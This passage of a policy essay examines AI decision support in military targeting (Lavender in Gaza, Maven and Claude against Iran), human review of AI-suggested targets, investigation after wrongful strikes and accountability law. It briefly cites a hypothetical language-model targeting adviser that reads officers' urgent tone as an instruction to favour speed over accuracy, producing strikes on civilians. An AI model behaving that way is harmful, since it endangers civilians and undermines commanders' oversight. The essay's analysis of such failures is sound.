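Reviewers also need to be able to say that they cannot tell. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice withheld judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. In one experiment, the 853 participants could not choose whether to receive the advice, which is closer to an analyst's position. A commander can suspend a target when the intelligence is too weak, but this safeguard depends on someone acknowledging that weakness.

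### Gaza and the reports about Lavender

Nobody seriously disputes that Israel has used software to help produce targets in Gaza, but accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results, especially those of Lavender, which marked suspected fighters.

The best-known figures come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

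Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They make this point in a footnote based on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, which is not enough to settle the matter. Practice may also have differed between units and months. Israel has not published review logs, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation by people who said they were present.

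If Kahn and colleagues are right, the concern is with whoever set the threshold rather than with the analyst. A lower threshold puts more people on the list, including more who do not belong there, so a conscientious analyst has more mistakes to find.

The evidence for the error rate is no stronger. cep quotes Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, as saying that only around 90 per cent of the targets identified were legitimate. That matches the 10 per cent error rate in the magazine's report and may well derive from it, so it should not count as separate confirmation. According to the magazine, its figure came from a manual check of several hundred of the system's selections. It therefore covers errors in the suggested targets, not in the strikes that followed review, and excludes harm to bystanders.

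### The 2026 war with Iran

The US armed forces have been more open about using AI against Iran. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, confirmed it was using a range of AI tools to manage data. In under a week its forces hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the United States had never carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.

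The main system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on a digital map. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command already uses it and that the deputy defence secretary wants to give it stable funding.

Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter quoted in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. It is unclear what "process" means here, and most of those 5,000 targets may never come close to being attacked.

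The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. The same report says the law makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where in targeting they may use AI. Hegseth's statement could be true even if people approve targets very quickly, so it does not show how carefully they review them.

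On the first day of the war, a strike hit an Iranian elementary school. Iranian media reported that it killed 175 people, most of them children. cep wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, operating within Maven, had identified the school as a target. Global Security Review considers bad data the more likely cause. cep's claim goes well beyond the public evidence. If an outdated record caused the strike, a person reading the same record could have made the same mistake without AI.

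cep concludes that in both Gaza and Iran the arrangements for human approval make real control improbable. That may be true, but neither country has published how long its reviewers take or how often they say no.

### The revised US targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of "Joint Targeting", its doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg first reported it on 25 June, from internal documents it had seen, according to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*. The Pentagon has not released the text, so public knowledge of it depends on Bloomberg's reporting.

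Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. Under the earlier procedures, a human operator started each action. The new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from operations. A defence official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

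Much depends on which steps the software may start. Letting it send a drone to take another look at a building may make civilians safer. But if it can add the building to a target list and match it with a bomb, the commander receives a finished proposal and has to find a reason to stop it. SoftwareSeni, a software company, says commanders will now monitor strikes that AI initiates, with perhaps seconds to veto them, but Amoussou's summary does not support so strong a reading.

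The idea that humans would supervise software instead of starting each step themselves is older than the doctrine. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said in The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

### How many wrong targets pass

Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of those errors, 50 wrong targets pass.

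Whether reviewers catch half depends on how long they look and on what evidence they have. A simple, invented model is

share of errors caught = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/5))

where t is the number of minutes spent on each target. More time helps, but the share never exceeds 60 per cent, because the other 40 per cent of errors come from false intelligence that nothing else in the file contradicts. The last row of the table adds a check against a separate source, such as a new drone flight, which catches 80 per cent of the errors that remain.

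| Review of each target | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds with the file | 4 | 96 | 6 |
| 9 minutes with the file | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 30 minutes with the file | 60 | 40 | 500 |
| 9 minutes with the file, then 9 with a separate source | 90 | 10 | about 290 |

Checking a separate source is far more effective than the half-hour review and takes only a little over half the time. If a second person spent the extra nine minutes reviewing the same file instead, about 42 wrong targets would still pass.

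The model also shows that a high number of strikes does not prove careless review. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 18 minutes each takes 300 hours, which fewer than 40 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. The US armed forces could easily have found that many people for the first day of strikes in Iran, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take nearly 190 people, and the armed forces could run short of drones to collect the new evidence before they ran short of analysts.

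Better software can still lead to more attacks on wrong targets. If the error rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent while the number of suggestions rises from 1,000 to 5,000, the number of wrong suggestions stays at 100. Reviewers who used to catch half of them may become less alert when only one suggestion in 50 is wrong. If they then catch only a quarter, they approve 75 wrong targets instead of 50. Assuming they approve every correct suggestion, the share of approved targets that are wrong still falls from 5.3 to 1.5 per cent, so an army could truthfully report that its targeting had become more precise even though it attacked more wrong targets.

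### The case that such tools protect civilians

The retired commanders interviewed by Schogol for Task & Purpose, a military news site, argue for using AI in target selection because, before AI, analysts had no time to look at much of what their sensors collected. Even the most careful review of a target file will not protect families in a building if nobody has watched the video that shows them moving in.

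Software can also free people to verify targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recall in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps using Maven did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. An army could assign some of the others to verification, but it could equally use the software to approve more strikes, and the software does not determine which it will do.

In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, AI advice improved people's accuracy on average. It raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so the net gain was about 3 points. People can also do great harm by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified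 the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification.

None of this shows that AI has reduced civilian deaths in a war. cep says there is no evidence of such a reduction and that the available evidence suggests the opposite. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, written by lawyers, raises the concern that armed forces will treat AI as the default solution to deeply contested problems such as targeting. Both sources are critical of current practice, but they are right about the missing evidence. To test whether AI reduces civilian deaths, researchers would need to compare deaths per strike on similar targets with and without the software, and no armed force appears to have published such figures.

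They would also need the total number of strikes. If the tools cut civilian deaths per strike by 30 per cent but triple the number of strikes, total deaths more than double. A faster campaign may end the war sooner, as supporters can argue, but commanders have often expected quick victories that did not come.

### Making approval a real check

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules, and for openness about how AI is currently used in them. A moratorium would remove the danger of people carelessly approving targets suggested by AI. Depending on how states defined "basis", it could also stop the use of software that finds civilians near a target. Armies that keep using these tools can make approval stricter in several ways.

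Before anyone approves a building as a target, the file should contain at least two dated sources, neither derived from the other, and a reason to believe that the enemy is using the building now. The software's score should not count as a source, because it only combines data already in the file. Detailed standards have a precedent in a 230-page Pentagon manual from 2016, described in FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, which sets out how staff should identify and approve targets. AI advice makes people less willing to say that they don't know, so the form should read "insufficient evidence" until a person fills it in.

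An **independent second check** needs care because it can improve overall accuracy while catching fewer of the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But the second person rejected wrong AI answers in only 47 per cent of disagreements, whereas people who received advice rejected them in 80 per cent. The method was more accurate overall because it accepted more of the AI's right answers.

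That trade-off suits sorting online reviews but not bombing, because a force can often attack a missed target later but cannot undo a strike. An army should therefore keep the separate judgements and drop the tie-breaker. The analyst should judge each target without seeing the software's label, and if the two disagree, staff should gather more evidence before anyone attacks. Even when they agree, both may be wrong, since people and AI tended to make the same mistakes, so the analyst should have at least one source that the software did not use.

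**Limits on daily volume** follow from the number of reviewers. Twenty analysts who each spend six hours a day on reviews, at 18 minutes a target, can handle 400 targets a day, and the rest should wait. Commanders in a major war will object that waiting can get their own soldiers killed. They can add reviewers, or set a shorter review for tanks in open country than for houses. But a minimum review time is easy to fake, because an analyst can leave a file open and do something else.

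For that reason the army also has to measure whether reviewers catch errors. The simplest measure is how often they reject suggestions, but a low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped looking. The army can tell these apart by planting errors of the kind certifiers would use in exercises. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors and reject 5 per cent of real suggestions, about 10 per cent of real suggestions are probably wrong, assuming that reviewers reject few good ones. If they catch only a tenth of the planted errors and still reject 5 per cent of real suggestions, about half of the real suggestions are probably wrong. With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

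Nobody should plant errors among live targets, because an error that reviewers miss could lead to an attack. During operations, a separate team could instead re-examine a random sample of approved targets using new evidence, before the strike if time allows. If the team finds 10 wrong targets in a sample of 200, the error rate among approved targets is about 5 per cent, give or take 3 percentage points.

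## Investigating violations after an attack

An army that has attacked the wrong target needs to find out whether anyone broke the law and how to avoid repeating the mistake. These aims often conflict, because a soldier who fears prosecution will say as little as possible, while the engineer who has to fix the software needs a full account.

### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I treat the worst violations, such as wilfully attacking civilians, as "grave breaches". States must search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and bring them before their own courts or hand them over to another state that will. States must also "suppress" all other breaches, for which discipline, new orders or better procedures may be enough. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study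 (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), adds that a state that does not investigate alleged serious violations itself breaches international law.

The wider duty is especially important for AI. Suppose a commander launches the loitering munition without checking an available drone image of the road. That may violate the rule of precautions, but failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime. Bo and colleagues warn that many investigations begin only when someone alleges a war crime, so lesser failures like this one can go unexamined. They expect such failures to make up a larger share of violations, because breaches involving autonomous weapons may more often result from many people's shortcomings than from one person's decision to kill civilians.

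The treaties do not specify how to investigate. The main guidance is the non-binding *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, which Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons wrote for the ICRC and the Geneva Academy in 2019. Under the guidelines, investigations should be independent, impartial, prompt and effective, which means that investigators should act in good faith and use all feasible means to establish what happened. "Feasible" is open to wide interpretation, since an army can say that its investigators could not safely reach the site.

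### From report to remedy

Suppose the munition has hit a bus. The army may learn of this from the soldier who launched it, from a routine assessment after the strike, or from villagers, aid workers or journalists. Routine assessments are probably the most common kind of inquiry, but they often focus on whether the attack achieved its military purpose, so the staff may record a success if the munition's last picture shows a burning vehicle.

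The commander should then preserve the evidence. At the site, this means collecting wreckage, taking photographs and recording the names of witnesses. If the fighting makes a visit impossible, investigators can use satellite pictures, hospital records and telephone interviews. The unit must save its digital records immediately, before the system overwrites them.

Next, someone decides whether the report justifies a full investigation. In the United States, according to Bo and colleagues, officials sort reports into "credible" and "non-credible" and investigate the credible ones. This may be the most important step, because a wrongly dismissed report usually goes no further. An officer from outside the unit involved should make the decision without demanding proof of a violation, since the purpose of an investigation is to look for that proof.

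If there is reason to suspect a war crime, criminal investigators should take over. Otherwise the military can hold an administrative investigation, which establishes facts, can look at training and procedures as well as individuals, and can refer the case to criminal investigators later. Some armed forces also hold safety investigations into technical failures. US Air Force safety investigators can promise witnesses that their statements will not be used to punish them. This helps investigators find the cause of a failure, but anyone seeking a conviction has to collect the evidence again.

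An investigation may lead to a trial, discipline, compensation, or a change to the weapon or the way soldiers use it. States also make "ex gratia" payments to victims without admitting legal liability. A family on the bus might receive such a payment without learning what the investigators found.

### Records that separate a design fault from misuse

Some governments expect autonomous weapons to make investigations easier. Britain has argued that automatic recording might improve accountability, and the United States has made a similar claim. They could be right, because forgetting and loyalty to colleagues can distort a soldier's testimony but not an automatic record. However, a munition's record can only help investigators if it is transmitted before the munition explodes.

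For the strike on the bus, investigators would need the software version, its settings, the camera images, and the score the munition assigned to each vehicle, including those it did not select. They would also need the time of each action the soldier took, what the soldier's screen showed, and the state of the radio link. The table shows how these records could support different explanations.

| What the records show | Probable explanation | Whom to question next |
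|---|---|---|
| The certified version scored a clear daylight picture of the bus at 94 per cent "armoured" | Fault in the software, which testing missed | Developers and testers |
| The munition ran a newer version than the certified one | Untested update | Whoever authorised the update |
| The search area included a town that the certificate ruled out | Misuse, or a warning that never reached the unit | The officer who set the area, and whoever briefed that officer |
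| Someone had lowered the score needed for an attack | Unsafe setting | Whoever changed it and whoever agreed |
| The soldier pressed abort in time, but the munition did not respond | Jamming or a failed radio link | Engineers and the unit's signals staff |

More than one row may apply. An officer may have drawn the area over a town while the software was also at fault. Without the records, the officer and those responsible for the software could blame each other.

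Investigators can test the first explanation by running the stored pictures through the exact version of the software used in the attack. If engineers have since retrained the software, the new version may recognise the bus correctly and hide the original fault. The army should therefore keep every version it has used and a dated list of changes.

A replay also helps when the software is opaque. Investigators can change one detail of the picture at a time, such as the luggage on the roof or the angle of the sun, and see which changes lower the score. This will not fully explain the software, but it may show which other buses are at risk.

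Decision-support systems need a different kind of record. Kwik's *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Asser Institute, 2025) describes a hypothetical targeting adviser built on a language model. Officers under pressure type their questions in an urgent tone. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and the officers approve strikes on civilians. If the army had kept only the list of approved targets, investigators would probably conclude that the officers were careless. To discover the fault, they would need the exact wording of the questions. They would also need the model's original answers, because a language model may answer the same question differently the next time.

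The records should go straight to storage that another part of the army controls, so that the unit under investigation cannot edit them. Bo and colleagues also ask whether outside investigators would get the same logs as the army's own investigators. If they do not, better recording could widen the gap between what a ministry knows and what anyone else can check.

### Why criminal intent is hard to prove

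At the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor who charges someone with attacking civilians must prove that the accused meant to attack them. If an officer deliberately sends the munition to a market, the recorded search area is good evidence of intent. State representatives at a SIPRI workshop argued that autonomous weapons could make intent easier to trace because users set the conditions for an attack in advance. This argument is persuasive for deliberate crimes but helps little when the officer was looking for tanks and the munition struck a bus.

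Even without AI, investigators can find that a deadly attack broke the law of armed conflict but was not a war crime. In October 2015, a US aircraft crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. US investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

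Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The answer matters a great deal for the loitering munition, because the typical wrongdoer will have used it recklessly.

Even under a recklessness standard, no one could be convicted if no one knew the whole risk. Suppose an engineer knew the software confused buses with armoured vehicles at dusk, but not that soldiers would use it then. The legal reviewer wrote a warning and assumed somebody would pass it on. The officer knew it was dusk but never received the warning. Criminal law does not add together what each of them knew. The distributed control that Ekelhof describes makes such cases more likely.

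Prosecuting the engineer would be even harder. The obvious charge is assisting a war crime, but the court's statute requires the engineer to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and few engineers want their software to fail. War crimes must also be connected with an armed conflict, and the engineer may have finished the work years before the war. Investigators would also have to identify the right person among designers, programmers and image labellers, possibly at several firms.

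Command responsibility looks more promising, because it makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. At the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be liable even if he or she only should have known about the crimes. Some scholars argue that a commander would be negligent for not installing an available update that he or she knew made a weapon more accurate. But commanders are liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and a soldier who made an honest mistake hasn't committed one either.

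There is also a dispute about how much warning a commander must have had. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected a negligence standard in the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić and required information that put the commander on notice of offences. The International Criminal Court's wording is broader, but even that standard might not be met after a first accident, because a fast autonomous system may give the commander no warning before the harm occurs.

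### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and victims do not usually have to show that any particular soldier had a guilty mind. This solves much of the problem of knowledge being spread across several people. If the engineer works for the army, the engineer's test report, the officer's order and the reviewer's lost warning are all attributable to the same state. If the engineer works for a private firm, the state is still responsible for what its own officials did with the firm's results.

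Malik and colleagues point out that when an army launches the weapon, there is no need to show that the state controlled the particular operation, because an army is an organ of the state. Some writers apply that very demanding test, which comes from the rule on private groups.

State responsibility still requires a breach. If the army tested the munition properly, respected its limits and checked the road, and an unforeseeable fault then destroyed the bus, the deaths may be a lawful accident. Critics have said that investigators reach this conclusion too often, and Bo and colleagues expect complex systems to make it harder to tell accidents from violations. They suggest that states list the kinds of technical failure in advance and keep thorough test records. An army could not then easily call a failure unforeseeable if its own tests had recorded it.

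A finding against a state is also hard to obtain. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and individual victims cannot bring cases there. Additional Protocol I makes states liable to pay compensation where a violation calls for it, but does not create a court where the bus passengers' families could bring a claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", a form of state liability for harm from autonomous weapons that would not depend on convicting a person. This would suit the bus case well, though governments have little incentive to agree to it.

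### Existing investigative bodies

Armed forces conduct most investigations themselves. Their investigators have the advantage of access to secret files and the power to order soldiers to cooperate. Bo and colleagues list the usual complaints about these investigations: poor records, more trust in military sources than in civilian ones, no standard procedures, and a tendency to treat every incident as a separate event. The last problem is especially damaging with AI because the same software may be making the same mistake in many places.

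Israel set up a standing fact-finding mechanism in 2014. Its members come from outside the chain of command they are examining, and they report to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The mechanism can work quickly. In April 2024, the army dismissed two officers within days of strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza. But the Military Advocate General's lawyers also advise the army on targeting, so the same office may have to investigate attacks that followed its own advice. The mechanism has not published any report explaining whether Lavender or Gospel contributed to a particular unlawful strike.

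The United States tried to correct some of these weaknesses in 2022 with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan called for standard assessments of reports of civilian harm, more use of outside information, and a new centre to help commanders learn from mistakes. It was designed to look for patterns, as an inquiry into faulty software would need to do. The United States uses AI in targeting more openly than any other country, but from 2025 the Pentagon cut back the offices that carried out the plan, which weakened its means of finding out what happens after an attack.

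Australia's inquiry into its special forces in Afghanistan shows what a determined internal investigation can uncover. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led it for the military's inspector general from 2016 to 2020. It found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. Witnesses had to answer questions, but prosecutors could not use their answers against them, so a new office had to build the criminal cases separately. The first murder charge came in 2023. None of the killings involved AI. The cases took many years even though the killings were deliberate, which makes them easier to prosecute than a software error.

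The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission is the outside body closest to what the treaties intended. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I created it as a group of 15 independent experts to examine alleged serious violations. Fewer than half of the protocol's parties have accepted its authority in advance, and it needs consent to investigate in all other cases. After the Kunduz attack, it offered its services to the United States and Afghanistan, but neither accepted. It began its first inquiry only in 2017, into an explosion that killed a paramedic on an international monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine.

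| Body | Independence | Powers | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary military investigators | Same armed forces, sometimes the same command | Secret files, orders to soldiers | Many inquiries, few prosecutions |
| Israel's mechanism | Outside the chain of command, inside the army | Refers cases to the Military Advocate General | Some quick dismissals, few prosecutions |
| US civilian harm assessment | Inside the defence department | Assesses reports and recommends changes; does not prosecute | Cut back from 2025 |
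| Australia's Afghanistan inquiry | Judge-led, under the military's inspector general | Could compel answers | 39 alleged killings identified; slow prosecutions |
| Fact-Finding Commission | Independent experts from many states | Needs the consent of the states concerned | First inquiry in 2017 |

More independent investigators tend to have less access. The commission is the most independent but can be refused entry, while an investigator within the military can read everything. The Australian arrangement is the best compromise of the five, since a judge with a military rank could both compel witnesses and understand their testimony. For a strike involving AI, such an inquiry would also need engineers who do not work for the supplier.

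### The Minab school strike

The most important recent test is the inquiry into the strike that opened the war with Iran, which hit a school in the southern town of Minab on 28 February 2026. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 123 children.

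The US military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to CNN reporting cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, when none had been published (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters).

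The best available account of the findings is second-hand. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the internal review, which the Pentagon had still not released. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises Bloomberg's report. According to the summary, the officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The newsletter also describes the Pentagon's civilian-protection office as "gutted". Its headline overstates the role of AI, which the officials named as only one of several causes.

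These causes are probably connected. An army with fewer analysts relies more on software, and software working from old satellite images will present what they show as current. The account fits Global Security Review's suspicion that bad data was involved. It does not establish cep's claim that Claude identified the school as a target, since "overreliance" could also mean that people skipped a check they used to make by hand.

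To settle this, the public would need to know the date of each image, what the software displayed, whether anyone looked for a newer image, and how long that person had. If a recent image was available and nobody checked it, the United States may have breached the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, even though nobody intended to kill children. The Pentagon could publish much of this information without revealing how Maven works.

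Outsiders can investigate too, but they lack the same records. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The Intercept published the investigation under a stronger title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The rise does not show that AI caused the deaths. Only the military knows which strikes used the software, and in 2017, the year Project Maven began, the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia and then attacked much more often.

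### Iterative assessment

Kwik focuses more on preventing further accidents than on assigning blame for the first. Under his "iterative assessment", an army uses what it learns from incidents in its legal review and in commanders' decisions. He assumes that everyone acts in good faith and has already done what the law requires, and asks what more they could do.

He illustrates this with a second hypothetical, in which autonomous drones kill several civilians over a month because the software misreads a pattern on the region's traditional clothing, but only from a particular angle. Testers had included local clothing but missed the fault. Several platoons have similar accidents, and each commander treats them as isolated.

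Most rules on repeating a legal review would not help here, because they apply only when the weapon or its use changes, and in this case only people's knowledge changed. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation" and argues that it should also lead to a new review. Reviewers would treat every approval as provisional, collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and revise the conditions of use quickly. In the drone case, they might ban the weapon in regions where people wear such patterns.

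Since a new review could take more than a month, commanders also have to act in the meantime. They should track civilian harm and report it to neighbouring units and up the chain of command. Kwik gives three examples of reasonable responses to the drone accidents: to stop using the drones, to check first that no local civilians are in the area, or to use the drones only for defence where no civilians are present. It would be unreasonable to keep flying them after checking only for patterned clothing, because nobody in the field has yet shown that the pattern is the cause. Precautions have to cover every plausible explanation until investigators can narrow down the cause.

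Sharing reports can reveal a problem that no single unit would recognize. Suppose 20 platoons each fly the loitering munition past 100 civilian vehicles, and eight platoons report one mistaken attack each. At the certified limit of 1 error in 1,000 encounters, about one platoon in ten would have a mistake, so each commander could reasonably blame bad luck. But all 2,000 encounters together should produce only about two mistakes, and the chance of eight or more is roughly 1 in 900. Someone who sees all the reports should therefore suspend the munition that day.

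Kwik accepts that this is best practice, not binding law, but argues that once commanders know of a risk, their duty of precaution requires them to respond to it. The main practical objection is that tracking civilian harm after every attack takes drones and analysts away from other work, and armies already neglect the assessments in their own doctrine. Automatic logs would reduce the burden, but they cannot show who was inside a building.

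Kwik notes that a commander who did not know of a risk lacks the guilty mind that a crime requires, even if the risk was technically knowable. This gives armies a bad incentive, because collecting reports, as Kwik advises, creates evidence against commanders, while collecting none keeps them ignorant and safer from prosecution. States could correct this by requiring armies to collect reports and disciplining personnel who fail to pass them on. Investigators should also treat a commander who promptly suspends a faulty weapon much more leniently than one who waits for certainty.

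### Telling legislatures within 72 hours

Everything described so far depends on the government keeping the records and choosing to look at them. Malik and colleagues propose that a committee of the legislature be told of certain decisions within 72 hours of authorisation. Their October 2026 paper concerns offensive cyber operations by autonomous systems that could affect civilian infrastructure, not air strikes, but secrecy poses much the same problem in both.

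The notice would confirm that the government had identified who deployed and who commanded the system, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would state the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects without disclosing the underlying secret evidence. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session and publish a redacted finding. Malik and colleagues rely on these interviews to discourage empty compliance, because several officials who could easily write a false summary would struggle to keep up the same false story under questioning. They admit that nobody has tested this, and that legislators often avoid such laborious oversight.

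They then scored six oversight bodies on access to secret material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six have some legal access to secrets and can meet in private. But a notice concerns one operation that is about to start or already running, and most of the laws that give the committees access exclude such operations.

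| Body | Legal access to secrets | Could it receive the notice today? |
|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Yes, but only for covert action under intelligence law |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | No, the law bars ongoing operations |
| Australian joint intelligence committee | Yes | No, the law excludes particular operations |
| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | No, the law bars ongoing operations and the government's instructions for them |
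| German parliamentary control panel | Yes, but the government can refuse | Doubtful, since it oversees the intelligence services and not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | No | No |

At most one of the six could therefore lawfully receive such a notice. Malik and colleagues checked this by having a language model code the same laws in three separate runs. All three runs also found that only the American committees clearly qualified. The runs agreed with one another on 30 of 36 entries, but exactly matched the paper's own scores on only 53 per cent. The check is weak support, since runs of one model may share misreadings, but the conclusion also follows fairly directly from the wording of the British, Australian and French laws.

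The American exception is narrow as well. When the armed forces run a cyber operation under military law, they report to different committees, in a quarterly briefing that covers all such operations together. By contrast, the defence secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive operation to kill or capture a particular person. Malik and colleagues reasonably conclude that Congress could extend this 48-hour deadline to other operations.

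For other countries, they recommend starting from Canadian law. A Canadian minister can stop the national security committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but the minister must give reasons, and the bar ends when the operation does. They would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start. The committee might have to wait before examining the record, but an official could no longer lose or rewrite it after something went wrong.

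The proposal has a loophole, which the paper acknowledges. If the duty begins only when the government finds that a commander is responsible for the system, the government can avoid the duty by never making that finding. The law should therefore attach the duty to the authorisation. For weapons like the loitering munition, the notice would have to cover a whole deployment, because no committee could read a separate notice for each of thousands of launches. A notice would also be of little use to committee members who don't know what to ask about it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions American legislators can ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

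## Proposals for international certification and review bodies

The state that uses a military AI system carries out most of the checks on it. Its lawyers review the weapon, its officials approve it, and its investigators decide whether an attack broke the law. Some states and scholars have wanted an international body to do part of this work.

### The mechanism that states turned down in the 1970s

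While drafting Additional Protocol I, some states proposed an international mechanism to assess whether new weapons were lawful. The proposal received little support, and states instead adopted the duty of national review in Article 36, according to Goussac and Liivoja's 2025 article for the Lieber Institute. The experts who prepared the negotiations had already discussed "the automation of the battlefield", along with lasers and microwaves.

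The reasons were probably ones that governments still give. An international body would have had to examine weapons before fielding, when their designs are most secret. It could also have told a state during the Cold War that it must not use a weapon its rival might be building. National review left both the information and the decision with the state, but it also means that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a review took place.

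### Sealed records of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) designed ways to check compliance with a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow armed drones under human control. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants such a ban.

Turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one may take only new software. In the munition's case, the difference is whether the software waits for the soldier's answer before diving. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and they expect states to find such a search far too intrusive. They would therefore check individual attacks afterwards:

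1. The operator's console saves the last moments before an attack, including what the screen showed, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software anyone may examine, computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if someone later changes even one bit of the record. The box stores the hash and the time.
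3. The state keeps the record itself. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and download only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
4. A second box on the weapon records when it fired and receives the console's code. The console's time must be earlier than the weapon's.
5. If there is enough evidence of an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash.

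The hash is a clever way to respect secrecy, because the state discloses a record only when something looks wrong. But it shows only that nobody has altered the record since the attack, not that the record was accurate to begin with, and Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The munition's explosion would also destroy the box on board. Inspectors could still compare the number of munitions used with the number of attacks that have codes. If the army has used 40 munitions but has codes for only 33 attacks, it would have to explain the other seven, some of which may have crashed or disarmed themselves.

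A sealed video of a soldier pressing a key also does not show that the soldier checked the target. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to apply the law without relying on the machine's target recognition or data processing. That would rule out much of the decision support that armed forces now use, so a government that depends on Maven would be unlikely to sign.

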